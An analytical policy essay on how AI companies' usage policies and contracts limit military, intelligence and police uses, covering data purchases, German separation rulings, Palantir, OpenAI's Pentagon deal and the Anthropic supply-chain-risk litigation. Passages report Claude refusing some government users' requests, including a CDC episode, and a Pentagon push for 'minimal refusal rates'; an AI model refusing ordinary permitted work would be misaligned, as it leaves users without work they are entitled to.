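### Buying the data

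A warrant requirement for these searches would not affect data that the government buys. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of location records. The government argues that this ruling covers only records it demands. It has a fair point that advertisers and foreign spies can buy the same data, so a ban on purchases would leave American agencies knowing less than their rivals, but unlike those buyers, the government can arrest the people whose data it buys.

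The military is a large buyer of commercial data. Just Security describes reports that US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) points out that even if only 1 percent of the app's users were American, that would be nearly a million people. The government has never published its legal reasoning on such purchases.

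Police agencies buy similar data. In March 2026 the FBI told the Senate that it buys location data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). The federal firearms bureau, the ATF, canceled a contract for warrantless phone tracking that June, and ABC News' *ATF cancels phone tracking contract after lawmakers raise concerns* (2026) suggests that it did so because of pressure from Congress. A rule against sharing data would not separate military and police uses if both can buy the same data.

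Intelligence agencies have had a common policy on buying commercially available data since 2024. It requires extra protection for sensitive data, such as a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information, but each agency decides what counts as substantial and which protections to use. The U.S. Space Force's *Headquarters Space Force Guidance Memorandum on Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (2026) is one service's attempt to put the policy into practice.

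Such internal rules can have some effect. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden that it kept the locations of American phones in a separate database. It said its staff had received permission to search the database five times in two and a half years, though outsiders cannot verify either claim.

Intelligence agencies are now more open about their data purchases than federal police are. They published their first report on these purchases in September 2026. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) is still asking Congress to make law enforcement agencies disclose what they buy. In 2024 the House passed a bill that would have stopped agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never took it up.

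### Germany separates the information

German law restricts how agencies share information as well as how they collect it. The Federal Constitutional Court set out the principle of informational separation in 2013, in its ruling on the counter-terrorism database. The intelligence services work under looser rules than the police, so police who could freely read intelligence files would get information collected by methods they may not legally use themselves. The court therefore allowed the intelligence services to share data with the police for operational use only when an outstanding public interest justifies it.

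The database was allowed mainly because it works like an index. A police officer who searches for a name sees basic details and learns which agency has a file. To read more, the officer normally has to ask that agency, which decides under its own rules on sharing. The officer can open the fuller database entry directly only in an emergency.

The court objected to a reverse search, in which an official could enter characteristics from the fuller entries, such as religion and training, and get back the names of the people who matched. Such a search lets the police benefit from the intelligence file without making a request to the agency that owns it. People would naturally ask an AI model this kind of question too.

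A 2016 ruling on the federal police added a more practical test. An agency may generally receive data from intrusive surveillance for a new purpose only if it could lawfully have collected the data for that purpose by equally intrusive means. The test applies to each piece of data and each purpose, which is an advantage over a ban based on who the user is. But a shared system would have to record how an agency obtained each item and keep that record attached when the item moved.

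In 2015 the German parliament let officials search the counter-terrorism database for links between people and groups as part of specific projects, which the original statute had not allowed. In 2020 the court struck down the part of that change covering criminal prosecutions because it did not require strong enough grounds for suspicion. In 2022 the court found that the rules for passing data from domestic intelligence to police and prosecutors were too loose.

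### Police software in Hesse and Hamburg

Separate files provide less protection if the police can learn as much by combining their own files. Hesse was the first German state to buy Gotham, an analysis platform from the American company Palantir (Bäuerle 2026, *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*). Hesse and Hamburg then passed laws that let the police search across their databases automatically.

The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on both laws in February 2023. It held that automated analysis intrudes on people's rights because it uses data for new purposes and can produce knowledge about a person that was in none of the files. The more data the police put in, and the more open-ended the method, the stronger their grounds must be. For the most intrusive forms, they need specific signs of a danger to something as important as a person's life. Neither law set such a threshold for analysis aimed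 at preventing serious crimes.

The judges accepted that officers under time pressure may miss connections in their own files that software would find. They were more worried about self-learning systems, because officers may be unable to follow how such a system reached its result. The court declared Hamburg's law void before the police there had used it. Hesse could keep using its software for a few months under stricter conditions while it wrote a new law.

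The software has continued to spread despite the ruling. Bäuerle describes a wave of new federal and state laws, two of which already face constitutional complaints. *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (Rohrbach 2026) reports that several state police forces now use automated analysis and that bills would extend it to the federal police forces. A government draft would also let investigators use it in criminal cases. *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall* (Brüning 2026) criticizes this draft for its low thresholds and for not requiring a judge to approve the analysis.

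The court showed legislators how to make the analysis less intrusive, chiefly by limiting which data go into it. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, complain that legislators have made little use of this. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, goes further and argues that merging the files is unconstitutional even before anyone runs a search. The merged pool includes data on victims and witnesses, and the laws set no time limits for keeping their data there.

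Botta's argument is strong against a permanent pool of data, but it would be harder to apply to an AI model that searched several databases only when an officer asked a question and kept nothing afterward. In that case, the limits on the search would matter more. The German rulings have repeatedly forced legislators to define those limits, but each time the police have kept the tool in some form.

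### The same platform for soldiers and police

Palantir also supplies both the military and law enforcement in the United States. Just Security reports that US intelligence agencies have used Gotham to combine different streams of data, and that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used another Palantir tool, FALCON-SA, to link government and commercial records. In April 2025, ICE gave Palantir a contract of about $30 million for a system to track migrants and manage deportations. That August, the US Army combined 75 contracts into one agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of Palantir software and services over ten years.

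This does not mean that the Army can read ICE's files. Palantir says that its customers control their own data and that it does not pool data between them. Its software can also restrict what each user sees and record each search, which could enforce a separation better than paper files did. But the customer sets those controls. Once two agencies store their data in compatible systems, connecting those systems takes much less work, so the separation depends more on the law.

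American law provides only modest protection against data sharing between agencies. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits it, but an agency can permit a transfer by declaring it a "routine use" of the data. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another, as far as the law allowed. The stated purpose was to find waste and fraud.

Removing names from shared files would not necessarily keep the files separate either. Older platforms mostly linked records that shared an identifier, such as a phone number. Language models can sometimes identify people from the content and style of their writing, and researchers have used them to match anonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles. An agency that received a file with every name and number deleted might still work out who was in it.

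## What do AI companies let soldiers, intelligence agencies and police do?

An AI company may forbid an agency to use its model to combine files and identify the people in them, even where the law allows it. A company's general usage policy applies to every customer, but a government agency can negotiate a contract that departs from it. Companies publish their general policies but keep most of their government contracts private, so outsiders often can't see the terms that matter most to soldiers and intelligence agencies.

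### Bans that companies dropped

Some early terms were simple bans. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both promises in February 2025. OpenAI prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it deleted the ban. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* describes the deletion as silent. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) describes that month's update only as clarifying the rules and adding guidance on particular services.

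Anthropic loosened its terms through contracts. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, for example to combat human trafficking or identify sabotage campaigns, according to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*. In 2025 all three companies and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to build prototypes for the US military, as Biddle reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

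OpenAI argues that democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves against adversaries who use it with less concern for rights. That is a good reason to lift a blanket ban on military work, since a model that translates manuals or checks supply lists harms nobody. But a company that can drop a ban on its own can't offer much assurance about what its terms will allow in a few years.

### Police facial recognition

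In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies restricted what they sold to the police. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon barred police for one year from using the face-matching feature of Rekognition, its image analysis service. Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until a national law regulated the technology.

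None of the three appears to have formally withdrawn its restriction. Amazon made its ban indefinite in 2021. In May 2024 Microsoft updated its terms for OpenAI models on its cloud service to ban facial recognition for US police departments.

The restrictions that Amazon, IBM and Microsoft placed on face matching are narrower than they first sounded. A Justice Department inventory that became public in January 2024 listed an FBI project involving Amazon's Rekognition service. Amazon replied that its ban covered only face matching by police in criminal investigations, and that the service had many other features. In 2023, IBM agreed to work on a British government biometrics platform that includes face matching, and it considered this work compatible with its earlier promise. Microsoft's restriction refers to police departments, so it may not cover a federal immigration agency.

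Police could also get facial recognition from specialist firms such as Clearview AI, which built its database from billions of online photos. The big vendors' restrictions probably changed who supplied the technology more than whether police had it. A similar restriction on frontier models might work better because fewer companies can build them, although police could still run an open-weight model themselves.

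### What the general policies allow now

Anthropic's current *Usage Policy*, which took effect on November 12, 2026, limits what people may do with Claude but doesn't exclude any profession. Users may not use Claude to develop or operate software for weapons, including targeting software. They may not ask it to decide or suggest whom to investigate, arrest, charge or sentence. They also may not use it to track people without consent, and the policy's examples of tracking include "battlefield management," predictive policing and monitoring in police investigations. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, based partly on misuse the company had seen in weapons development and surveillance.

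Unless a special contract applies, Anthropic restricts soldiers about as much as detectives. Neither may ask Claude to identify the people in the phone records, camera sightings and broker data from the earlier example.

Police can use Claude for office work. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* let police in more countries use it for call-center support and document summaries. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) confirmed that back-office and some analytical uses were still allowed. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*, Anthropic's limits on surveillance frustrated law enforcement agencies.

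Anthropic treats immigration differently from policing. An official may ask Claude to recommend whether someone should get asylum, but not whom to detain. A qualified person must review the asylum recommendation, and the applicant must be told that AI was involved. The policy doesn't explain what happens when one decision leads to the other, for example when a person who loses an asylum claim can then be detained.

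OpenAI relies more on approving customers. Since November 20, 2026, nobody may use its services for national security, intelligence or law enforcement without the company's review and approval. The previous policy, from October 2025, required approval for national security and intelligence but did not name law enforcement, according to a summary in ConductAtlas' *Usage policies*. Each approval applies only to a particular partner and use. The policy doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing its approvals, so the public may never learn what OpenAI has allowed a police force to do.

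| Customer | Anthropic, from November 12, 2026 | OpenAI, from November 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Military | No weapons software or battlefield management without a special contract | Needs approval |
| Intelligence | No tracking of people without a special contract | Needs approval |
| Police | Office work and legal research, but no tracking or decisions about suspects | Needs approval |
| Immigration | Recommendations on legal status with human review, but none on arrest or detention | Needs approval for law enforcement, and human review of high-stakes actions |

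Other companies' general terms have fewer rules specific to soldiers and police. The December 2024 version of Google's generative AI policy prohibits tracking people without their consent and making unsupervised automated decisions that harm their rights. It has no separate rules for defense, police or immigration customers. xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 has none either. It bans helping with weapons of mass destruction and otherwise mostly requires users to obey the law and avoid harming people. Microsoft's most specific limit on a public agency is on police use of facial recognition.

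### Anthropic's exceptions for governments

Anthropic may relax its usage policy for a government customer if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. It considers the agency's legal powers, the independence of its oversight, and its willingness to keep talking to the company. The December 2025 version of Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what the company may allow. The bans on domestic surveillance, censorship, malicious hacking and the design or use of weapons stay in place.

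This is close to a pure role restriction. An analyst could ask Claude to find links among suspected foreign spies abroad, but not among a group of Americans at home.

The addendum for Anthropic's government models was looser than that public page suggests. When the company's dispute with the Department of War began, the addendum still barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These bans are narrower than the public ones on weapons and domestic surveillance. They don't cover a missile that a person decides to fire or the surveillance of a single American. The department rejected even these two limits, and the dispute went to court.

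### "All lawful purposes"

OpenAI has published only some clauses of its February 2026 contract with the Pentagon. The first lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes," consistent with its operational requirements and established safety and oversight procedures. The other published clauses are exceptions to that permission. If no exception clearly covers a use, the Pentagon may proceed as long as the use is legal, and its own lawyers will usually be the first to decide that.

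Some of the exceptions only restate rules that already bind the department. When it handles private information for intelligence purposes, it must comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA and Executive Order 12333. Complying with these rules, at least as the government interpreted them, did not prevent mass surveillance. Mike Masnick of Techdirt objected that the NSA relies on the executive order to collect Americans' information overseas, DigitalToday reports. Laperruque adds that the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under a provision of FISA.

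### "Intentionally" and "deliberate"

On March 2, after heavy criticism, OpenAI added language forbidding the department to "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals," including deliberately tracking them with purchased data. The government considers buying such data legal, so the addition seems to go beyond the law as the government reads it.

Critics doubt that it offers much protection. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may not cover Americans whose data the military collects while looking for someone else. If the military bought another dataset like the one from the Muslim prayer app, it would probably receive many Americans' locations without intending to track any of them. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the wording would let the department do nearly anything and then call it an accident.

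The word "surveillance" may be a bigger problem. Laperruque explains that the government has long used it to mean collecting data, not searching that data later. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubts the Pentagon would call it surveillance if a model compiled dossiers on Americans from existing databases. Carson isn't neutral, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but Laperruque raises much the same concern.

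In OpenAI's favor, the clause also covers "tracking," "monitoring" and the "use" of purchased data, which suggests that it includes analysis, but the published text doesn't define those words. Anthropic's general policy is clearer because its ban on tracking expressly includes analyzing data collected earlier. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that searching old logs to follow someone therefore breaks the rules just as live tracking does.

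The March addition also leaves out many of the people immigration agencies look for, because in US surveillance law "U.S. persons" generally means citizens and permanent residents. OpenAI's July 2026 principles for national security work partly fill this gap. They rule out mass surveillance of anyone within a government's jurisdiction and cover analysis as well as collection. They also prohibit automated findings that someone meets the legal standard for arrest or detention.

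OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applies these principles to its existing work for the Department of War. But OpenAI wrote the principles itself and can revise them, and they don't exclude investigations, intelligence operations or offensive military operations as such. The company expects to clarify them case by case, much as courts develop the common law. It has promised to share the resulting precedents within the company, but outsiders will have trouble relying on them without being able to read them.

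### Keeping out the intelligence agencies

Laperruque thinks excluding defense intelligence agencies such as the NSA is meaningful because they have access to surveillance data. But he asks what happens in a joint task force that includes intelligence staff, or when an intelligence agency asks another unit to run a search for it. If the exclusion only restricts who operates the model, an Army unit might be able to run the search and pass the answer to the agency.

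Carson doubts that the contract contains the exclusion, because it would keep the model out of urgent intelligence work. Even if it does, the exclusion may be temporary, since Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, has said she would want to work with the NSA under the right safeguards. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, thinks OpenAI can settle such questions only by releasing the contract.

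### Soldiers who guard immigration agents

The clause on policing bars use for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law." Suppose troops like those sent to Los Angeles in 2025 prepare for an immigration raid by asking OpenAI's model which roads to block, where to place a perimeter and which reports of nearby protests look serious.

OpenAI's contract allows the soldiers' work if the "constitutional exception" that the Defense Department claimed in 2025 is valid, because the work then either isn't law enforcement or is law enforcement that the law permits. Judge Breyer rejected that exception, but the Ninth Circuit put his order on hold. OpenAI would have to decide whether to accept a trial judge's view over that of the Defense Department, its customer.

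The department would have an easier case if the president had invoked the Insurrection Act, if a police force had asked for intelligence analysis on drug traffickers, or if the soldiers were detaining migrants in a national defense area on the border.

So the Act's exceptions, including the disputed ones, also apply to the clause. The clause could still add to the Act's weak enforcement, because a breach would give OpenAI grounds to terminate the contract.

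### Does the contract freeze the law?

OpenAI replied that the contract fixes the surveillance and weapons rules in force at signing. That would matter if Congress weakened FISA or the Pentagon rewrote a directive, but the reply doesn't mention the law on military policing. The published clauses specify a dated version only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The unpublished clauses may do so for other rules.

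Tying a contract to the law as it stood when the parties signed also leaves in place exceptions that already existed, such as the Insurrection Act, and doesn't stop government lawyers from reinterpreting the same text. Laperruque points to the Justice Department memos after September 11 that claimed a legal basis for dragnet surveillance and torture. The department later withdrew them, but officials treated them as the law for years.

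Mulligan replies to such criticism that cloud deployment, which keeps the model off the weapons, matters more than the contract's clauses. This addresses the concern about autonomous weapons fairly well, since they may have to work without a connection, but it is less reassuring about domestic surveillance, because an analyst can search records in the cloud. The Intercept also cites a CNBC report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that Defense Secretary Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the technology.

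OpenAI had not announced any further changes to the published clauses by late July 2026. In September, Biddle reported on a different document, an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract that included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates." A separate paper indicated that OpenAI had agreed to the expanded version on February 6. OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that the company rejected this language and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI may well be right, but a contract is hard to enforce when even the government's lawyer is unsure what it contains.

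### Which terms go beyond the law?

| Term | What it restricts | Stricter than the law? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic allows foreign intelligence analysis but not domestic surveillance | Role | Yes |
| Anthropic bars suggestions about whom to arrest | Task | Yes |
| OpenAI requires approval for police and national security work | Role | Yes, until OpenAI approves |
| OpenAI's contract excludes defense intelligence agencies | User | Yes |
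| OpenAI's contract bars deliberate tracking of Americans with purchased data | Task and data | Probably |
| OpenAI's contract bars autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Task | Barely |
| OpenAI's contract bars law enforcement unless the law permits it | Role | Barely |

The government can reasonably say that vendors should ask only for the last two kinds of terms, because elected officials and courts should decide what soldiers may do. OpenAI partly agrees, and its principles leave hard choices about force and privacy to governments that answer to their publics and respect the rule of law. The companies defend stricter terms by arguing that AI can make lawful surveillance far more extensive than legislators expected when they wrote the law.

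Bans on tasks are easier to apply than bans on roles. Anthropic's ban on using Claude to suggest whom to arrest applies equally to a soldier, a sheriff's deputy and an immigration officer, so nobody has to determine which of them is using it. But the ban also stops military police from using Claude to identify a suspect in a theft on their own base, even though the Posse Comitatus Act has always let them investigate such thefts.

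## Can a company hold a government to its usage policy?

Anthropic had few ways to enforce its usage policy on the Pentagon, even while the two were on good terms. Judge Rita Lin found in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the policy was purely a contractual limit. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, gave each prompt a risk score but could not block a request. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or their scores, so it would have had no direct way to find out if an analyst had used Claude to watch thousands of Americans.

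The department still disliked the policy enough to try to shut Anthropic out of government work. Two courts have ruled on that attempt, with opposite results. Neither had to decide whether the department must accept a vendor's limits, because everyone, including Anthropic, agrees that the department may choose another vendor.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

For more than a year the department raised no objection to Anthropic's terms, which allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The department gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

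In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic had different reasons for the two bans. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. A better model could remove that objection. The company had a similar worry about surveillance, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But it also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law "was not written to address," an objection that grows stronger as models improve.

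In a memo on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. After that, the department could not accept Anthropic's two bans without making an exception to its own policy.

The private talks stayed polite, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. But two episodes made officials wary. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, says Anthropic's leaders told him on December 4 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. Michael thought the executive was questioning whether that use was proper. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to it,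 and the court record doesn't show what the executive was worried about.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency.

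Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president make companies prioritize defense orders. He suggested it could force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the other that Claude is essential to it. The government did not carry out the second threat, so no court has decided whether the law could make a developer abandon its usage policy.

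Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said the technology could not support some uses safely and reliably.

On the afternoon of February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Lin noted in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that this ban would disqualify a defense contractor that used Claude to run a customer service chatbot.

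Agencies with no part in the dispute obeyed within days. The Treasury stopped using Claude, and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the immigration agencies, ordered firewall blocks against it. Civilian law enforcement therefore also lost access to Claude, although the dispute was over military terms and not law enforcement uses.

Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth's announcement, and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letters the same day.

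### Why there are two cases

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic received two letters and had to challenge each in a different court. It filed both cases on March 9.

The first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010, and only the Pentagon can use it. It concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Anthropic challenged its designation under this statute, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, before Judge Lin in San Francisco.

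The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. It covers interference by "any person," not just an adversary, and adds "manipulate" to the list of what that person might do. Companies must take challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Lin's court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
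| Who can use it | The defense secretary | The head of any executive agency |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition of a risk? | No | Yes |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |

### Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Lin blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27. By then the government had abandoned the argument, which Michael had made in his memo, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The company can replace it with a new version only after the department tests and approves that version.

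The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin replied that many technology vendors could try the same. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

She found that distrust was not enough under the 2010 statute. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts, such as planting malicious code, not at a vendor openly insisting on its terms. She called the government's interpretation "breathtakingly broad" because it would let the secretary label any stubborn supplier a potential saboteur.

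The procedure was also defective. The secretary must determine that less intrusive measures are unavailable and explain to Congress which ones the department considered. Hegseth asserted that none were available but did not say which ones had been considered. The department's own rules call for a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government also conceded that no statute let Hegseth ban contractors from unrelated business with the company.

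Lin's most far-reaching finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Michael had written that the risk increased as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric." The government answered that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not believe this, because the department had accepted the restrictions for years and raised the idea of a supply chain risk only after the dispute became public.

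The evidence on motive is more mixed than she acknowledges. Hegseth's ultimatum made the penalty depend on whether Anthropic signed, not on whether it kept quiet, which suggests the contract mattered a great deal. But a contract dispute doesn't explain why the government also banned Claude from agencies that had no objection to its terms, or why officials announced the punishment on social media before anyone had written the risk assessment.

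### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the government

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, refusing on April 8 to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

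At the hearing in May, two of the three judges focused on how unpredictable AI models are. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box." Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted.

The D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on September 25, 2026. Katsas, in the majority, relied on the fact that Anthropic trains limits into Claude as well as setting them by contract. Those limits had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. This left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed, which the majority considered a risk that the 2018 law covers.

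Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. He found that the department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and its reasons, then given it a fair chance to respond. The 2018 law lets an agency delay notice when there is an urgent national security need. On the speech claim, he concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential, not because the company favored regulating AI. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a passage in which the majority left the balance of risks to the president and the secretary.

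The majority has a good point about training. A contract can permit a use that the model still refuses, and a commander cares about what the model does. But there is little evidence that this had happened to the military. The best documented refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude. Anthropic fixed the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

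The reasoning also applies well beyond Anthropic. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and none can fully predict how its models will behave. If that is enough to justify exclusion, an agency could exclude almost any AI vendor it had a dispute with. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what might count as a supply chain risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own statements pointed to different threats.

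The ruling could matter for policing too, because the head of any executive agency can use the 2018 law. If a vendor refused to let immigration officers use its model to choose whom to detain, the homeland security secretary could argue that the refusal made the model unreliable for lawful work, and could cite the D.C. Circuit's decision.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that she thought Anthropic did fall within the law's definition of a supply chain risk, but this is almost certainly a slip for "did not." The majority had found that Anthropic met the definition, so agreeing on that point would be no reason to dissent. She had also sharply criticized Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May.

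If so, her disagreement with Katsas and Rao starts with the meaning of the statute, as Lin's would. Her case is harder to make than Lin's was, because the wording of the 2018 law does not require an adversary. But that wording begins with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce," so a judge could fairly read "manipulate" as something of the same kind, which a published usage policy doesn't easily fit.

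### Where the cases stand

The two rulings are compatible on the definition of a risk because the statutes differ. They are much harder to reconcile on speech and fair process, because there both courts were judging what happened in the same few days in February and March.

For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Lin ruled against the wider measures, which were a government-wide ban and a boycott of Anthropic by military contractors.

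On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. His prediction rests on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive, a fairly small sample.

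It is unclear whether the government has appealed Lin's August ruling. It did appeal her March injunction, but both sides asked the Ninth Circuit to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### A license for any lawful purpose

Hegseth's January memo applies only to military contracts. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, drafted a similar clause for civilian ones. The clause would require the vendor to give the government an irrevocable license to use its AI system for any lawful government purpose. It would also bar the system from refusing a request because it violated the vendor's discretionary policies.

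This clause would do more to erase role restrictions than the Pentagon's policy does. A vendor that sold a model to one agency for office work could not prohibit another agency that bought it on the same terms from using it to choose whom to investigate. Legal limits such as the Posse Comitatus Act would still apply, because the uses they forbid are not lawful. But the clause would remove any separation between military and police uses that existed only in a vendor's policy.

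GSA asked for comments on the draft. It is unclear whether the agency has adopted the clause in any form. Even without adoption, vendors could see from the draft what terms to expect if they wanted federal business.

### The case against a vendor veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Behind the insult is a serious argument that such decisions belong to the government, not a company. Voters can replace a president, Congress can change the law and judges can interpret it, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives, so soldiers should not follow their rules instead of lawful orders.

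There is also a practical objection to vendor restrictions, because military planners need to know in advance what a tool will do. If every vendor had its own list of forbidden uses, a commander would have to remember which model could help with which task. Terms like "mass surveillance" also need interpreting, and the vendor's interpretation might change at a bad moment. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief on the government's side. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor of a mission-critical tool reserves control over lawful uses.

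His complaint is most persuasive when applied to the phone calls that Michael described. A commander can plan around a fixed ban, perhaps by using another model, but a company that can grant exceptions during a crisis becomes part of the operation. Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, but a rigid limit would have been easier to defend.

Private limits are also an unreliable way to protect the public, as Google and OpenAI showed when they dropped their early bans.

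### The case for letting vendors refuse

Anthropic's supporters reply that refusing to sell something is not a veto, because the government remains free to hire a competitor or build its own model. Hegseth made the same point when he told Amodei how many other vendors he had.

Developers also know things about their models that customers may not. In a January email, Amodei said Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the department's expertise. A manufacturer that thinks its product will fail in a certain use has good reason not to sell it for that use, whoever the customer is.

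This argument works better for weapons than for surveillance. Engineers can measure how often a model misidentifies a target, but they have no special authority on how much privacy Americans should have. For surveillance, the company has to argue that "lawful" is a weak limit, since the government's own lawyers usually decide what the word covers and the people under surveillance can seldom sue. A vendor may be the only outsider able to object before the surveillance begins.

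Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and so did employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity. Both groups might have been expected to side with the Pentagon.

Neither side's principle settles the whole dispute. The government is right that lawful military decisions belong to officials who answer to voters, but that doesn't oblige every company to equip them for every lawful use. The government didn't need to show that companies have such an obligation in order to stop buying Claude.

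### What bargaining power is left?

A vendor's refusal has less effect when a rival will accept the work. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic, on terms that start from "all lawful purposes." Anthropic's position may have helped OpenAI's critics demand tighter wording a few days later, but the department still had a frontier model.

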